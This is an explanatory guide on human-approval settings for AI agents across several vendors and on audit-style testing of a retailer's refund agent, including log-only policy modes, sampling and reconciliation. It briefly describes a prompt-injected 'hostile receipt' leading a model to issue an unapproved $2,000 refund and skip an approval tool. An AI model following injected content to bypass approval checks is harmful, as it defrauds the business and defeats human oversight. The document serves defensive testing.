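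In Glean, a builder can let an agent use a new tool without confirmation by ticking one box, because the administrator's setting for new tools already starts at "Yes". Yet Glean says that running without confirmation "requires explicit configuration at both the admin level and the agent builder level", which sounds like a decision for two people. A builder at the retailer could connect a new refund tool, tick the box and let the agent pay customers overnight without any approval.

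Glean also warns that its software doesn't automatically restrict destructive tools. A new tool that deletes customer records is as eligible as one that comments on a support ticket, until someone excludes it. The retailer's administrator should set the refund tool to "No" before any builder uses it.

Users can sometimes remove the prompt too. In Glean's plugin for coding tools such as Claude Code, they can turn off the confirmation requirement for an application in their own settings. An administrator who has read only about the two switches would not know this.

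### The same setting five months earlier

In June 2026, Glean's *Run actions without user confirmation* gave a different account of the administrator's setting.

| Question | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What has to change before a background run can write without approval? | The administrator has to set "Run without user confirmation" to "Yes" | The builder has to tick a box, because new tools are already eligible |
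| How much does the administrator's setting cover? | A whole pack of actions | A single tool, or the write tools of one connected server |
| Can an employee in a live session lose the prompt? | No, it appears "regardless of this setting" | Yes, if the tool is eligible and the builder has ticked the box |

Suppose the retailer checked the setting in June, saw that unconfirmed background runs were off by default, and left it alone. When Glean changed the default, tools that nobody had set explicitly took the new value, "Yes", while tools that an administrator had set to "No" kept that value. The retailer's refund tool would have become eligible for unconfirmed background runs without anyone at the company changing anything. An important control is therefore worth setting explicitly, even when the default is already the value the company wants.

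Some of the changes made Glean stricter. In April 2026, Glean's *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions* stated that confirmations did not apply to "plan and execute" steps, in which an agent works out how to complete a task. By November, the confirmation prompt also appeared when such a plan ended in a write. A company that rejected Glean in April because of this gap would have been right at the time, but its reason would have been out of date by November.

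Documentation doesn't always show whether the product changed or only its description did. In November 2025, Glean described "Run without user confirmation" as letting agents skip the confirmation prompt in live sessions if the builder opted in and the end user consented. The June page said the prompt would still appear in live sessions and described skipping it there as a separate feature. Glean may have changed the software twice, or the June page may have described two similar settings imprecisely. A company that needs to know how the setting behaves has to test it in its own account.

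Glean warned in November 2025 that defaults can change, and told customers to check each action's setting in the administrator's console. A claim about a default therefore needs a date. Glean's pages are undated, so the retailer should save a copy and note the date it read them. *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026), a guide to building approval steps on Microsoft's cloud, states that it follows Microsoft's documentation as read on 9 November 2026.

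### A feature both available "now" and "In development"

Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls*, a Copilot Studio roadmap entry published on 1 September 2026, states that builders can "now" require a person's approval before an agent runs a specific tool. The same entry lists the feature as "In development", with release planned for September 2026.

Microsoft probably wrote the description for the day of release and published it early. The entry proves that Microsoft had announced the feature, but not that customers could use it. A retailer that relied on the word "now" could have designed its refund process around a switch that wasn't yet available to its builders.

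A planned release month doesn't prove that a feature was released either. In June 2025, Microsoft (2025) published another roadmap entry, for a process in which users ask an administrator to approve agents. Its status was still "In development" on 23 March 2026 and had changed to "Launched" by 10 July. Microsoft also announced that Copilot Studio's AI approvals would become generally available on 28 October 2025. The copy of this notice on the website of itelio, an IT company, opens with an update that Microsoft has postponed the release and will announce a new date. The old date remains in the text below, and someone searching for it could easily miss the update.

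The retailer can settle the question by looking for the approval switch in its own Copilot Studio account, next to the tool it wants to control. Even a documented feature that has been released may be unavailable because an administrator has disabled it. Microsoft gives this as a possible reason why a customer can't see a screen for reviewing agents that operate a computer.

The roadmap entry also doesn't specify who would approve a refund. Approval requests appear in the channel where the agent is deployed, such as Microsoft Teams, which works for an agent that serves employees. But if the retailer deployed its refund agent in a customer chat, the request might go to the customer, and the entry doesn't mention sending it to anyone else.

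### Three features that could all be called human approval

Copilot Studio has had other features that a salesperson could describe in much the same words. In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) presented a "human-in-the-loop" feature, a tool that a builder adds to an agent so it can ask a named person for information or approval.

Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, describes hooks, a feature Microsoft released as a preview in late September 2026. A hook runs a workflow whenever a certain event occurs. One such event comes just before a tool call, and the workflow can then refuse the call. Gomez contrasts hooks with ordinary tools, which run only when the agent selects them as relevant.

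For the camera refund, that difference determines whether the approval is reliable. A model misled by the hostile receipt could issue the $2,000 refund without calling the tool that asks a supervisor, but it couldn't skip a hook that way. According to the roadmap entry, the planned approval switch would also pause the call regardless of the agent's instructions.

Hooks work only for agents built on one of Copilot Studio's underlying systems, which Microsoft called the GitHub Copilot harness when it released hooks. Microsoft has since renamed it the Microsoft Copilot harness, according to a note at the top of Moore's *Build apps, workflows, and agents together* (2026). Someone who searches the documentation under only one name may miss a restriction that applies to their agent.

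Bertram gives a more general example of the problem, in which three teams each say their system requires human approval. The first system posts a card in Microsoft Teams, but no process waits for the answer. The second sends a true-or-false approval value with each request, and the software making the request fills it in. The third stops the run before the tool call and resumes it only after an identified person has decided. Only the third system has a confirmation gate, so a buyer should ask the vendor what stops while the person is deciding.

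The same ambiguity affects records of past approvals. In *What proof of human presence must mean*, an opinion article for the trade publication Biometric Update, Gervais considers a file transfer that a system labelled "human-approved" because a face or fingerprint matched an employee's. The match doesn't prove that the employee was there at that moment, or that they meant to send that file to that recipient. Gervais wants vendors to state whether their product detected a touch, verified a user, checked for a living person, or obtained confirmation of the details on the screen.

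### HiveMQ's timeout

HiveMQ sells software for connecting industrial machines, and its agents can adjust alarm thresholds or stop a production line. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* divides their actions into three "lanes". In the autonomous lane, the agent acts without asking. In the supervised lane, it asks a person but may go ahead if nobody answers. In the controlled lane, it acts only after a person explicitly approves.

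By default, a new HiveMQ agent executes every action immediately, without asking for approval. So it can be true that HiveMQ supports human approval even if nobody at a factory using it has ever approved an agent's action. Approval is also available only for agents that run under HiveMQ's orchestrator.

The timeout rules are harder to interpret. If nobody answers a request, the software looks for a timeout setting in this order:

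1. a setting for that particular action;
2. a setting for the lane;
3. a setting for the whole agent, which starts as "Continue" after five minutes;
4. a built-in default, also "Continue" after five minutes, which customers can't change.

"Continue" means that the agent executes the action as if a person had approved it. Yet HiveMQ says that an action in the controlled lane won't run if nobody answers. That is true only if someone has set the lane, or the action itself, to "reject", which HiveMQ recommends but lists as optional.

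Suppose the retailer had a similar product, put refunds in the controlled lane and left the other settings unchanged. If a $2,000 request arrived at midnight and nobody responded, the order of settings implies that the agent would pay it at 12:05 a.m., but the description of the lane implies that it wouldn't. Perhaps the software treats the controlled lane as a special case that the list leaves out. A builder can find out by sending a harmless request, leaving it unanswered for five minutes and checking whether the agent acts on it.

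One of HiveMQ's sample prompts could also mislead a reviewer. The agent is waiting for permission to change a threshold, but the question begins "I adjusted the threshold" and asks whether this was appropriate. The reviewer might think the change has already happened and that ignoring the message is harmless, but in this example ignoring it lets the change go ahead. A builder who copies sample text should check that it describes what the software is about to do.

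### Salesforce's guardrails

Agentforce Vibes is Salesforce's assistant for software developers. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* lists three modes:

| Mode | What runs without asking | Effect of the "safety guardrails" |
|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Nothing | None |
| Run safe defaults | Actions that only read, and commands on an approved list | They are the approved list |
| Bypass (trust all) | Everything, including file edits and commands | None |

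These guardrails are a list of commands that may run without a prompt, so adding an entry gives the agent more freedom, even though the name suggests a barrier. Salesforce warns against broad entries such as `git *`, which covers every git command. The list applies only to commands typed into the command line, not to file edits or tools connected from other systems.

A manager who asks whether the guardrails are in place could get a truthful "yes" about an assistant that runs everything in Bypass mode. Asking which mode each developer uses would be more informative.

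Salesforce calls "Run safe defaults" the recommended starting point, but that doesn't establish that every new installation starts in that mode. Vendors often recommend one setting and ship another, so a buyer should look up both. Salesforce is clearer about a separate switch, off by default, that automatically approves non-destructive changes made through its own connected tools. When it is on, destructive actions such as deletions still need approval unless someone has changed the setting for that tool.

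### Swan's list of tools

Swan, an agent for sales teams, asks before deleting a campaign or removing a contact from a customer database, but not before making routine updates. An administrator can change this by setting most tools in a list to "always ask" or "never ask". Swan's documentation lists exceptions in both directions.

The list shows the email tool as set to "never ask", but automations still need approval to send email unless an administrator has explicitly chosen that setting. Because the list shows the same value in either case, a screenshot of it wouldn't reveal whether a company's automations need approval.

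The opposite exception is more dangerous. When an app starts a write, Swan rejects some kinds of tool outright but runs the rest immediately, even if the administrator has set them to "always ask". Swan also doesn't pause for tools that another company's agent calls directly. If the retailer's refund tool worked like this, a supervisor would see requests that began in a chat but never learn of refunds that began in an app.

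The scope of an approval or rejection depends on the channel. On WhatsApp and Telegram, one response applies to every action waiting in that conversation, so a user who means to approve one email may also approve a deletion. The company also has no single setting that requires approval for every tool, so an administrator has to go through the list and then test the routes it doesn't govern.

Swan deserves some credit for publishing these exceptions. A buyer who only counted documented gaps would judge it less safe than a competitor with a shorter help page.

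### What the AI Agent Index could find out

The 2025 AI Agent Index surveys documentation across the market. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents from public sources such as help pages, demonstration videos and governance documents. They opened accounts and tried demonstrations where they could, but ran no experiments on how the agents behaved.

Seven of the researchers compiled the entries, each covering certain fields for all 30 agents to keep the entries comparable. A second person reviewed every entry, and the group settled 37 disagreements by discussion. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the drafts. About 23% responded, with substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Most of the Index's entries therefore rest on what the companies had chosen to publish.

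Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Most of these gaps, 135, were in the eight fields on safety.

| Type of agent | Safety fields with no public information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise agents | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat agents | 42 of 96 | 44% |

The enterprise figure is based on eight safety fields, which cover guardrails, isolation of the agent from other systems, the kinds of risk tested, internal test results, outside testing, performance benchmarks, programmes for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. Approval settings belong to a different group of fields, so the figure doesn't measure them. An enterprise vendor can document its confirmation prompts thoroughly and still leave most of the safety fields empty.

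An empty field for known incidents may also mean that there are none to list. The Index lists incidents or security concerns for three of the 13 enterprise agents: Google Gemini Enterprise, Microsoft Copilot Studio and ServiceNow. If the other ten all count as empty, that field contributes ten of the 69 gaps. Without it, the count is 59 of 91, or 65%, so this field doesn't explain the high share of gaps.

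In the Index, "None found" means the researchers found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed that the feature didn't exist. For example, they found no documented way to stop HubSpot's Breeze agents. HubSpot may have a stop button that it hasn't described publicly, so a buyer should ask rather than conclude that there isn't one.

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) didn't distinguish missing information from a confirmed absence. It covered 67 systems with 33 fields each, and used "None" or "Unknown" when no information was available. A reader comparing the two editions could mistake an old "None" for a confirmed absence.

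HubSpot's entry also shows why a default has to be read with its exceptions. "Approval required by default" is accurate for a newly created Breeze agent, but it would mislead a company whose agents run mostly overnight, because automatically triggered runs can go ahead without approval. HubSpot has had the product tested for security weaknesses, but Staufer and colleagues found no published methods or results, so readers can't tell whether anyone tried to get past the approval step.

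For platforms like this one, the Index describes the most capable agent that a customer could easily build. A retailer's agent may have fewer tools and stricter settings than the entry describes, or lack an optional protection that the entry lists.

The Index's entries also go out of date. They describe products as of 31 December 2025, according to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the project's account of its methods. Rework's *Before You Turn on HubSpot's Breeze Agents* reports that in March 2026 HubSpot added controls that let administrators require review before an agent writes to a customer record, or exempt certain writes from review. A buyer who relied on the Index in December 2026 would miss these controls, and even one who knew about them would still have to find out whether they cover agents that start automatically.

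### Common claims and the evidence they need

The retailer can use the following table when it compares vendors and when its own staff report that a control is in place. It has to get most of the missing evidence from its own account, by exporting the current settings or testing with a harmless action.

| Claim | What it proves | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Write actions require confirmation by default" | The vendor intends new agents to start with a prompt where the feature applies | The current setting for each tool and agent, and a test in every channel and in a background run |
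| "Administrators can require approval" | The option exists | Proof that an administrator has turned it on for the refund tool |
| "Both the administrator and the builder must allow unconfirmed runs" | The product has two settings | The default of each, and the names of the people who can change them |
| "Builders can now require approval" | The vendor has announced the feature | The release status, and the switch itself in the company's account |
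| "The action won't run if nobody answers" | The vendor intends it to fail safely | The timeout setting for that action, and a test in which nobody answers |
| "Safety guardrails are in place" | The product has a feature with that name | What the guardrails restrict, and the modes in which they work |
| "This tool always asks" | The setting shows that value | Tests in which a chat, an app, an automation and another agent each start the action |
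| "A human approved this action" | The software recorded an approval | Who approved, what they saw, and whether the same details reached the payment system |
| "The product has passed a security test" | Someone carried out a test | The date, scope and results, and whether the test included the approval step |
| "None found", in a survey of products | The researchers found no public information | A written answer from the vendor, then a test |
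| "A person reviews every request" | The process includes a person | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch |

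## Testing the controls in a live deployment

Once the refund agent is running, the retailer no longer has to rely on the vendor's description of the controls. It can read the settings in force and submit refunds that the controls should block. It can also use the methods auditors have long used to judge whether a company's controls work.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing companies listed in the US. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* separates two questions about a control:

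- **Design effectiveness:** Would the control prevent or detect errors and fraud if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed?
- **Operating effectiveness:** Does the control operate as designed, and does the person performing it have that authority and competence?

A $500 refund limit has a design fault if it lets a customer collect three refunds of $400, and careful operation won't fix that. There is an operating fault if an administrator has switched off a well-written limit, or if the supervisor in a sound review process has never learned to read the warehouse record.

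The PCAOB recommends checking the design of controls with a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction through the company's systems and asks staff at each step what they are supposed to do. A walkthrough of the camera refund would start with the customer's message and end with the $2,000 entry in the retailer's accounts.

### From asking to re-performing

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the evidence they ordinarily produce, here from least to most:

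| Kind of test | Applied to the $500 limit |
|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the administrator whether the limit is on |
| Observation | Watch a supervisor handle a request for a larger refund |
| Inspection | Read the exported settings and the log of past refusals |
| Re-performance | Send a $501 refund and see whether any money moves |

Inquiry alone is not enough to conclude that a control works. An administrator can honestly answer "yes" after looking at the wrong switch.

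According to the PCAOB, auditors can't infer that a control works from the absence of errors. They have to test it directly. If an agent with a $500 refund limit has never proposed a larger refund, its record looks the same whether or not the limit works.

The builder shouldn't run these tests alone, because a builder wants the agent to pass. The PCAOB tells auditors not to use the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are.

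### What a SOC 2 report covers

A vendor may offer the retailer a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report as proof that its platform is well controlled. For this report, an outside auditor examines the vendor's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy (KPMG, *SOC2*, 2025).

A-LIGN's *A Guide to SOC 2 Reporting* distinguishes Type 1 reports, which cover the design of the controls at one point in time, from Type 2 reports, which also evaluate how the controls operated over a period. The PCAOB says that comparable reports used in financial audits provide no evidence of operating effectiveness if they don't include tests of operation.

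Even a Type 2 report may not cover the feature the retailer cares about. The vendor's management chooses which services and categories the auditor examines, so an audit limited to security may not test whether the platform processes refunds correctly. The report also can't cover an approval feature that the vendor released in September if the review period ended in June.

The vendor also expects its customers to run some controls themselves, which Linford & Company's *SOC 2 Type 2 Reports* calls complementary user entity controls. In Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report Example* (2026), a sample from a compliance firm, the auditor assumes these controls were in place when giving an opinion on both design and operation. For an agent platform, they would probably include setting the refund limit, choosing the approvers and removing the access of employees who leave. A vendor can therefore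 have a faultless Type 2 report even if the retailer's own refund limit doesn't block any refunds.

### Two switches and a status

The retailer should begin by checking the current settings, because they determine how to interpret every later test. On AgentCore, two separate switches can put the $500 rule into log-only mode, in which the engine evaluates the rule and records the result but doesn't block anything.

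One switch belongs to the policy engine as a whole. Whoever attaches the engine to a gateway sets its mode to ENFORCE or LOG_ONLY. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* advises testing in LOG_ONLY first, so an engine can easily stay in that mode after launch because nobody remembered to change it. The other switch belongs to each policy, which is either ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* shows how they combine:

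| Engine's mode | Policy's mode | Can this policy block a refund? |
|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE | ACTIVE | Yes |
| ENFORCE | LOG_ONLY | No |
| LOG_ONLY | ACTIVE | No |
| LOG_ONLY | LOG_ONLY | No |

A third field, the policy's status, is easy to confuse with these switches. In a sample listing from AWS, a content filter has "status: ACTIVE" next to "enforcementMode: LOG_ONLY". This filter can't block anything, so "ACTIVE" evidently means that the policy exists and is ready for use. The listing doesn't show the engine's mode, which is part of the gateway's configuration, so the retailer has to read both the listing and the configuration.

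Kanno (2025), in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, tested a policy engine in log-only mode while the service was still in preview. The policy limited refunds to $1,000, but the tool reported a $2,000 test refund as successful. The gateway's application log recorded it the same way as a permitted $500 refund. Only the trace, a separate record of how the system handled the request, showed the engine's decision, DENY. The dashboard also counted such requests as denials, so a manager could wrongly conclude that the refunds had been blocked.

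Switching a single policy to log-only mode can block requests if the policy is a permit, or let them through if it is a forbid. If the retailer's only permit for refunds is log-only, the engine refuses every refund by default, and customers soon complain. If the rule forbidding refunds above $500 is log-only while a broader permit stays active, large refunds go through without approval, and customers have no reason to complain.

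Log-only mode is still a good way to test a stricter rule. AWS counts the requests whose outcome the rule would have changed, and treats a count that stays at zero as a sign that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic. But a faulty rule can also keep the count at zero. If the refund tool works in dollars and the builder wrote the limit as 50,000 cents, the rule will never match. The retailer should send one refund request that the rule ought to refuse and check that the count rises.

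### A test plan for the refund agent

AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* tests a rule that allows refunds below $1,000 with requests for $500 and $2,000. Both would give the expected result even if the builder had mistakenly set the limit at $900 or $1,500. The retailer needs to test amounts much closer to the limit.

Like AWS, a company should send most of its test refunds straight to the gateway, bypassing the model. A test that goes through the model may not reach the limit, because the model may never propose a forbidden refund. It proposed none in 59 of Stettler and colleagues' 60 runs. The direct calls should carry the agent's identity, because the rules may treat the tester differently. A few tests should go through the agent to confirm that its refunds take the same route.

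The tests have to run on the live system because a copy has its own settings. Employees can buy the test items with company cards so that the money stays with the company if a control fails.

The expected results below apply if the agent may refund up to $500 without approval, one customer may receive at most $500 in 24 hours without approval, and each approval covers one exact refund.

| Test | Expected result | Likely cause of a failure |
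|---|---|---|
| Refunds of $499, $500 and $501 to three customers | The first two go through, and the third needs approval | `<` in place of `<=`, or an engine in log-only mode |
| A refund of −$600 | Refusal | The rule checks only that the amount is no more than $500 |
| Three $400 refunds to one customer in one chat, then three to another customer in separate chats | Only the first refund to each customer goes through | The total restarts with each session |
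| A $2,000 refund that a returns form starts at night | No payment, and a request in the supervisors' queue the next morning | Background runs skip the approval, or the saved request disappears |
| A $2,000 request that nobody answers | No payment after the time limit, and a task for the next working day | The timeout means "continue" |
| Approval of $600, followed by a $2,000 refund on the same order | Refusal | The approval covers the tool instead of the exact call |
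| The approved $600 refund, sent twice at the same moment | One payment | The software marks the approval as used only after paying |
| An employee requests a $2,000 refund through the agent and tries to approve it | The system rejects that approval but accepts a colleague's | The log names the agent as the requester |

AWS's sample refund tool takes whole dollars, hence $499 and $501. A tool that works in cents needs 49,999, 50,000 and 50,001.

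The negative refund comes from a warning in the PCAOB standard about automated controls whose designers assumed that all amounts would be positive. A refund of minus $600 is below the $500 limit, so the limit alone would allow it, and a badly built payment system might charge the customer.

The night test should include a $40 refund that is expected to succeed. According to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, requests without a session identifier fail if any rule on the engine uses session history. A background program that doesn't send one would then be unable to issue any refunds, and a tester who tried only the $2,000 refund would mistake the failure for the limit working.

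For the same reason, the tester should read the cause of each refusal. AWS includes the cause in the gateway's response, such as that no policy applied to the request. If the gateway refuses the $501 refund because a login token has expired, the test hasn't shown whether the limit works. The tester should also check the payment system to confirm that no money moved.

Sending the approved refund twice at the same time tests whether one approval can let both through. In a sample rule from AWS, a completed transfer uses up the approval, but the service records the completion only shortly after the call finishes. Two simultaneous refunds might both go through before either is recorded.

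If the retailer requires two approvals for very large refunds, it should also test whether one supervisor can give both. AgentCore's history rules count approvals, but AWS warns that they can't verify that different people gave them.

The hostile receipt has to go through the agent, because the attack targets the model. The model's output may vary between runs, so the tester should try several wordings and repeat each one. No money should reach the other card in any test, even if the model proposes sending it there.

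### Matching payments to decisions and approvals

These tests cover only situations that somebody thought of. Reconciliation covers every refund by comparing the money that left the company with the records that should explain it. The retailer can automate most of it and run it daily:

1. Export the day's refunds from the payment provider.
2. For each refund, find a policy decision with the same identifier, order, card and amount. The decision has to be "allow", from an engine in ENFORCE mode.
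3. For each refund above $500, find an approval with the same details. It has to predate the payment and be unexpired, and the approver can't be the person who requested or edited the refund.
4. Check that no decision or approval matches more than one payment.

The export has to come from the payment provider because the gateway's log can't list refunds that bypassed the gateway. The PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, makes the same point about accounts, where checking recorded items can't reveal omitted ones. Whoever runs the reconciliation should download the export personally. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* treats evidence that an auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly.

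On AgentCore, a policy decision may be spread over two records. In Kanno's examples, the application log contains the refund amount and a trace identifier, while the trace contains the decision and the engine's mode. Traces are visible only after a one-time setup, according to AWS. In 2025, AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources* reported that the service indexed only 1% of spans (the individual steps within a trace) as searchable summaries by default. At 1,000 refunds a day, a search of those summaries would miss nearly all the refunds, so the retailer should use the full span log.

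A mismatch can have several causes:

| Finding | Possible meaning |
|---|---|
| A payment without a policy decision | The refund bypassed the gateway, or the log is incomplete |
| A payment with a "deny" decision | The engine is in log-only mode |
| A payment above $500 without an approval | A broader permit let it through, or the approval record is missing |
| An approval by the person who made the request | The check against self-approval failed |
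| Two payments for one approval | Someone reused the approval, or a restarted run paid again |
| An approval without a payment | The customer is still waiting |

The retailer can't show that its control worked on an unmatched refund. The PCAOB tells auditors that they should ordinarily count an item they can't check as a failure of the control. This doesn't prove theft, because the customer may have been owed the money. The PCAOB notes that a payment without evidence of the required approval can still be proper.

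The retailer should do the same with any unmatched refund that used the agent's payment key. Employees who issue refunds by phone need a separate key and their own records, or their refunds will also appear as unmatched and make the agent's hard to find.

A small unmatched refund deserves as much attention as a large one, because if a $40 refund can bypass the gateway, a $2,000 refund probably can too. The PCAOB likewise judges a fault by the errors it could let through, whether or not any have happened.

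However, reconciliation can miss a refund for an item that the customer never sent back, because the payment, the decision and any approval can all match.

### What a clean sample proves

Comparing the daily sample of small refunds with the warehouse's records can reveal those errors. A clean result is stronger evidence when the sample is larger.

If a share p of refunds contains a failure, the chance that a random sample of n refunds contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

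**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n**

| Random cases checked, with no failures | 95% upper bound | Small refunds affected each day at that rate | Money affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 44 | About $1,750 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9 | About $360 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | About $36 |

In a matching example from the PCAOB, an auditor who can tolerate a 5% failure rate may accept a control after finding no failures in 60 items, but may reject it after finding two or more. A single failure in 60 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 7.7%. A retailer that expects an occasional failure could plan to test 93 cases from the start, because one failure in 93 still keeps the bound at 5%.

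A clean sample of 60 refunds is weak evidence that the agent's error rate is below 2%, because an agent that gets 2% of refunds wrong will still produce a clean sample 30% of the time. The retailer would need about 150 clean cases to put the upper bound on the error rate at 2%.

The large refunds should be checked individually instead of sampled, because there are only 20 a day and each mistake is expensive. The PCAOB similarly has auditors individually examine any item for which the risk of sampling isn't justified. It also says that sampling generally doesn't suit controls that depend mainly on the separation of duties. The retailer tests those controls with the reconciliation, which covers every approval, and the attempted self-approval.

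Sampling is also poor at finding fraud. Suppose one person obtains 20 fraudulent refunds among the 27,000 small ones in a month. A random sample of 300 has only about a 20% chance of including any of them, and the checker may not recognise one because the person has tried to make it look genuine. If the checker does find one, the retailer should look for others with the same customer, card or employee instead of recording a failure rate of one in 300. The PCAOB says that finding fraud ordinarily calls for a broader inquiry than finding an honest mistake.

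Failures with a common cause can all start at once, so a random sample of November's refunds is a reliable guide only to November's failure rate. If a change on 1 December makes every overnight refund skip its check, the failure rate for those refunds jumps from zero to 100%, and the November sample would not reveal this. Taking all 60 cases from one afternoon would be even worse, because they would share the same settings, the same model and perhaps the same supervisor.

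Repeating the same test on a fixed rule adds little, because the engine gives the same answer each time. Sending the same $501 refund 60 times is in effect one test. The retailer learns more from sending different amounts by different routes.

### When to test again

The retailer doesn't have to repeat every test each month. The PCAOB lets auditors rely on an earlier test of a fully automated control if they verify that the control hasn't changed since. The company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations also have to be effective, and the auditor has to keep testing them. A change to the tables or values that the control uses matters as much as a change to its code.

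For the $500 limit, the retailer can save a copy of the rules, both log-only switches, the tool descriptions and the permissions of the payment key after a successful test. Software can compare the live settings with this copy every day. A difference that nobody planned is a reason to investigate, and even a planned one calls for new tests:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model, model version or system prompt | Tests through the agent, including the hostile receipt, and the sample that measures its error rate |
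| A new tool or a changed parameter, such as dollars to cents | Amounts around the limit, and the route that refunds take |
| A new default or product update from the vendor | The settings in force, the background run and the unanswered request |
| New permissions, payment keys or approvers | The self-approval test, and an attempt to reach the payment system without the gateway |
| An edited policy | Every test of the amounts and totals that the policy covers |
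| New supervisors, or a sharp rise in refunds | Planted errors, to measure the catch rate |

AWS says a policy change takes a few seconds to apply. The tester should wait briefly after making one, because a test sent immediately might run against the old rule.

The comparison can miss changes inside the vendor's own software, which a cloud vendor can update at any time, as Glean did with its confirmation default. The PCAOB considers reliance on an earlier test especially suitable for purchased software that is very unlikely to change. Cloud software can change without notice, so the retailer should rerun the whole plan every few months even if nothing appears to have changed. The PCAOB also has auditors vary their tests from year to year to make them unpredictable. The retailer could run its plan on a Sunday night one quarter and during a sale the next.

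### The record needed to change a limit

Suppose the retailer lowered its limit to $187.50, based on the break-even calculation, and a manager now wants to raise it to $500. The manager should show how often the agent was wrong on refunds between those two amounts, judged by what the warehouse later found, rather than point to past approvals.

If a review costs $3 and catches 80% of mistakes, reviewing a $500 refund costs more than it saves on average once the agent's error rate falls below 0.75%. A random sample of about 400 refunds with no mistakes would put the upper bound on the error rate at that level. To allow for one mistake in the sample, the retailer should plan for about 630 refunds. Supervisors see about 80 refunds in this range each day, so 400 would accumulate in a week, but a sample spread over two months is better evidence because it covers more situations.

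The catch rate also has to be current. If a low catch rate is the only argument for the higher limit, the retailer should try to improve the reviews before dropping them.

Past results may also understate future fraud. While supervisors review every refund above $187.50, people with false claims have a reason to ask for less. Once they learn that $500 goes through without review, some will ask for $500. The retailer can reduce this risk by raising the limit in steps and checking a new sample after each one.

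Tightening a limit requires less proof than loosening one. The PCAOB notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. One unexplained payment that bypassed the gateway is enough reason to stop the agent's automatic refunds until someone finds the cause.

If the retailer is tightening a rule because of cost, it has time to try the stricter version in log-only mode first. A trial before it first lowered the limit from $500 to $187.50 would have shown that the change would add about 80 requests a day, which would take supervisors four more hours.

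The retailer can't safely test a looser limit by switching the old rule to log-only mode, because the rule would then stop blocking refunds. But once the retailer has decided to raise the limit, it can keep the old rule in log-only mode to identify the refunds that now go through without review, and draw its next sample from those.

The retailer should keep a record of each change with the old and new limits, the model version, the sample and the test results. Someone other than the proposer should approve the change. The record should also state in advance what results would lead the retailer to reverse the decision. For the $500 limit, that could be four or more mistakes in the next 400 refunds, which would put the estimated error rate above 0.75%.
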